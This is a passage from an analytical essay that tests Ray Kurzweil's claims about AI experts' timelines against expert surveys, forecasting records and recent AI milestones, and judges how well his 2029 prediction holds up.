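The charitable reading is that Kurzweil correctly remembers that most AI researchers he met thought his date was absurdly early, but is careless with the figures. Another of his anecdotes supports this. As a teenager he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the perceptron. In both the 2016 panel and the 2024 book, Kurzweil says the machine recognised printed letters but failed when he changed the typeface. Rosenblatt told him that adding more layers would fix the problem, but admitted he had not tried it. Kurzweil dated the visit to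 1962 on the panel and to 1964 in the book, though the substance of the story stayed the same.

Kurzweil is less reliable when he recalls audiences. In the summer of 2023 he said that five years earlier he had asked a room who had a smartphone and only a few hands went up, which seems implausible for 2018. In October 2024 he said that fifteen years earlier he had asked people whether they would carry a phone around, and "maybe 80%" said they would not. As in his Stanford story, 80% of a crowd doubts a technology that he sees coming. He probably did face doubtful audiences about phones, but the 80% is not reliable as a measurement in either story.

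Some experts did think human-level AI was a century off. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist who also spoke at AI@50, was asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. He changed the question to when they would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and said this would take well over 100 years, perhaps many hundred, and would not happen in Kurzweil's lifetime. If a few people of Brooks's standing told Kurzweil this around 2000, he had good reason to remember it. But Kurzweil also spoke at Carnegie Mellon in October 2000, where most of the panel expected machines to match human reasoning within 50 years, according to Scientific American.

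## Whether experts have underestimated AI progress

The lesson people draw from Kurzweil's story could be right even if nobody at Stanford took a poll. They argue that AI experts around 2000 expected human-level AI to take a century, that Kurzweil expected it within thirty years, and that progress since then has fit his date much better than theirs. They conclude that when experts are cautious today, we should assume they are too cautious.

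Kurzweil tells the story to defend his predicted date, and Diamandis retells it as an admirer of his record. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, a summary of a podcast the two men recorded, has a heading about why his "30-Year Predictions Keep Landing" and adds that people finally believe him. Speakers usually leave the audience to infer what the story implies about today's experts. That inference is the weak step, because it generalizes from one forecast by one group to experts in general.

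### Whether the experts moved to 2029

Kurzweil supports the argument by saying that pollsters have repeated the question every year and that the experts' forecasts have gradually moved to 2029. There is no sign of an annual poll. Researchers have surveyed experts every few years since 2005, asking different groups different questions, and none of the main surveys has produced a median forecast near 2029.

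In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled people on when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025, first circulated in 2014). The median answer from 170 respondents was 2040, but many of them were conference-goers with a special interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy, reviewing such surveys in 2016, thought only one of the poll's four groups avoided the usual sampling problems. That group was the 100 most-cited living AI scientists, 29 of whom replied, with a median answer of 2050.

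AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a similar survey from 2019.

| Survey | Taken | Respondents | Median forecast | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
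| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 296 | 2059 | 40 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then came thirteen years closer to Kurzweil's 2029 in a single year. The 2019 team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part in surveys. If so, the true medians were even further from 2029.

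Experts surveyed in 2026 still disagree with Kurzweil. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave that April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date with even odds would be somewhere in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave 2047 on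 the same assumption.

A March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence points the same way, though it concerned a method rather than a date. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make predictions, did move sharply towards Kurzweil's. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the site's median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Kurzweil may have this in mind when he talks about experts changing their views. But Metaculus only opened in 2015, and its users are not a sample of AI researchers, whose forecasts can differ a lot from other people's. In a 2017 survey that AI Impacts lists, 200 AI experts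 gave a median of 2061 and 548 non-experts gave 2039.

### Asking about jobs instead of tasks

A small change of wording can turn a forecast of a few decades into one of about a century. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median forecast was 2116 for full automation and 2047 for "every task". In 2022 the medians were 2164 and 2060.

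The answers about tasks and occupations ought to be close together, because a machine that beats people at every task would also beat them at every job. When asked about occupations, respondents may have been thinking of the whole job, including the awkward physical parts, or of how long employers would take to switch, although the question was about what would be possible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers to both questions and points out that people report the earlier date far more widely than the later one.

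A version of Kurzweil's story set in 2023 would be accurate. In a survey that year, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers put the automation of all jobs 93 years away. The same survey put the automation of all tasks 24 years away.

Wording has had even stranger effects elsewhere. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), which criticizes the panel's questions, cites a 2023 survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they had to give odds of one in some number, with examples such as lightning strikes. Forecasts of human-level AI are unlikely to be that sensitive to wording, but a survey median still depends partly on how the question is asked.

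### Forecasts that came too late

Nobody can check the surveys' forecasts of human-level AI until it arrives, but many experts have also forecast smaller milestones, and their worst recent miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

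When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025 about a solution by 2040, the experts were more divided. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A solution doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but it came in about one year, and the panel was considering a fifteen-year window.

Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd included embarrassing forecasts of his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panellists', but the score had reached 94% by September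 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

In the spring of 2026, an AI model also came close to experts' year-end forecast within weeks. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

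Even forecasters known for early dates have underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that AI was speeding up AI research more than they had expected. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose its automated ones. The group's most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

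These misses come from a short period of unusually fast progress, and from benchmarks and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. Earlier forecasts did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey after ChatGPT had surprised the public, and concluded that the experts had got the pace "just right". The author admitted that deciding when AI had reached a milestone was subjective.

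Forecasts for 2025 had mixed results. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people, many of them already worried about AI and expecting it to advance quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found their median forecasts mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. On FrontierMath, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model were too cautious. According to Todd's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 had beaten their median forecast for the end of 2025 by the end of 2024, and people who answered after the announcement forecast much higher scores. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output so far.

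### How close AI is to human level

The claim that AI has passed human level is easiest to defend in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the best systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and lists the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's internal Claude models in November 2026. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The declaration, which appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, criticises how AI companies have gone about this, so the signatories had no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's abilities.

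That is one profession, or part of one. Chatbots can also pass for people in short text conversations, so AI has met the loosest versions of the Turing test, though nobody has tried the two-hour interviews of the Kapor bet. People disagree about whether AI can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. AI clearly doesn't meet the strictest definitions of human-level AI, since machines cannot yet do every physical job better and more cheaply than people. Nor do they match every human at everything, a milestone Kurzweil now predicts for 2029.

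Office work falls in between. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They projected success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. "Success" means work of barely adequate quality, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires beating nine professionals out of ten. But the models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones are much stronger.

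People who predict AGI don't always say which of these meanings they have in mind. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining the term, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, wonders how anyone will score it. Kurzweil told Diamandis that people would see many things resembling AGI in 2026 but "really won't be convinced" until later. In September 2026 he was still predicting AGI for about 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

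The dispute hardly matters for a forecast that AI would match people at intellectual work in 2100. Such a forecast, made in 2000, would be right only if progress almost stopped for some seventy years, which seems very unlikely. One can still defend a forecast that machines will take until 2100 to do every job, including plumbing and nursing, more cheaply than people, though it is bolder than it was a few years ago.

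If human-level AI arrives in 2029, the 2016 survey will be much better evidence that experts seriously underestimated AI progress than Kurzweil's story about the Stanford poll, because the survey recorded researchers' answers. The median estimate from its 352 respondents was 45 years, but the actual wait would have been 13.

### Forecasts that came too early

A rule that experts forecast too late would have failed badly in the first decades of the field, and anyone who adopted it in 1965 would have been wrong for the next half-century. That year, Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both forecasts.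 Open Philanthropy cites Moravec's recollection that John McCarthy started the Stanford AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

The Archive also quotes Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that he was confident exponential growth would give computers "humanlike abilities by around 2010". This is awkward for Kurzweil's admirers, because Moravec used much the same method, extending a curve of computing power until it matched the brain's, and missed by at least sixteen years. By April 2000 he was saying it would take thirty or forty more years.

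Experts still predict AI advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them too early. Those four include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, and the Archive collects only failures, so we can't use either to estimate how often experts are early. They do show that the dates experts give can be too early or too late.

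A more careful study, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), reached a similar view. It examined five famous predictions about AI, some hopeful and some sceptical, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. Overconfident forecasters give too narrow a range, so progress can turn out either faster or slower than they predict. The study also found that models tend to be more accurate than expert judgement. This gives Kurzweil some support, since he had an explicit model of computing power, though not of the software.

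Choosing Kurzweil as the example in 2026 also makes forecasting look easier than it was. In 2018, for a book of interviews, Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI to guess when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined, and the other 18 gave years ranging from Kurzweil's 2029 to Rodney Brooks's 2200. With guesses spread over 171 years, somebody was likely to come fairly close and look prophetic afterwards.

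### Kurzweil's record and his unchanged date

The best answer to the charge of selection would be a long record of other successes, which Kurzweil's figure of 86% is meant to provide. It is the share of his predictions for 2009 that he judged entirely or essentially correct in his own 2010 review.

Volunteers judged the same book's predictions for 2019 much more harshly in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), rating more than half of them plainly false. The organiser still praised Kurzweil for writing his predictions down with dates, which few futurists do, and suspected that most people would have done worse. Some readers had suggested that his predictions for 2009 were mostly correct by 2019, meaning he gets the facts right but the timing wrong. The organiser proposed checking the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039, but warned that the score should rise anyway because many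 of the predictions, once true, stay true.

If Kurzweil tends to be about ten years early, a reader who trusted his record in 1999 should have adjusted his 2029 prediction to about 2039. That prediction, which made him famous, would then be one of the exceptions to the pattern. This doesn't make it worthless, but the rest of his record cannot also serve as proof that he knew the year.

Kurzweil's defenders can fairly reply that he named 2029 in advance and has kept to it for 27 years, rather than giving many dates and later pointing to the one that worked. Nor was he picked out in hindsight from hundreds of forgotten futurists, since by 2002 he was prominent enough for Kapor to bet against him. A fixed date is also easy to score. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, have changed their forecasts repeatedly as new evidence came in.

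Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and much that happened between 1999 and 2026 should have moved a careful estimate one way or the other. Language models, for example, did not come from copying the brain. Kurzweil kept the same date while his reasons for it and the abilities he expected changed. His consistency shows that he didn't cheat by moving the date, but it is weak evidence that he understood in 1999 why human-level AI would arrive in 2029.
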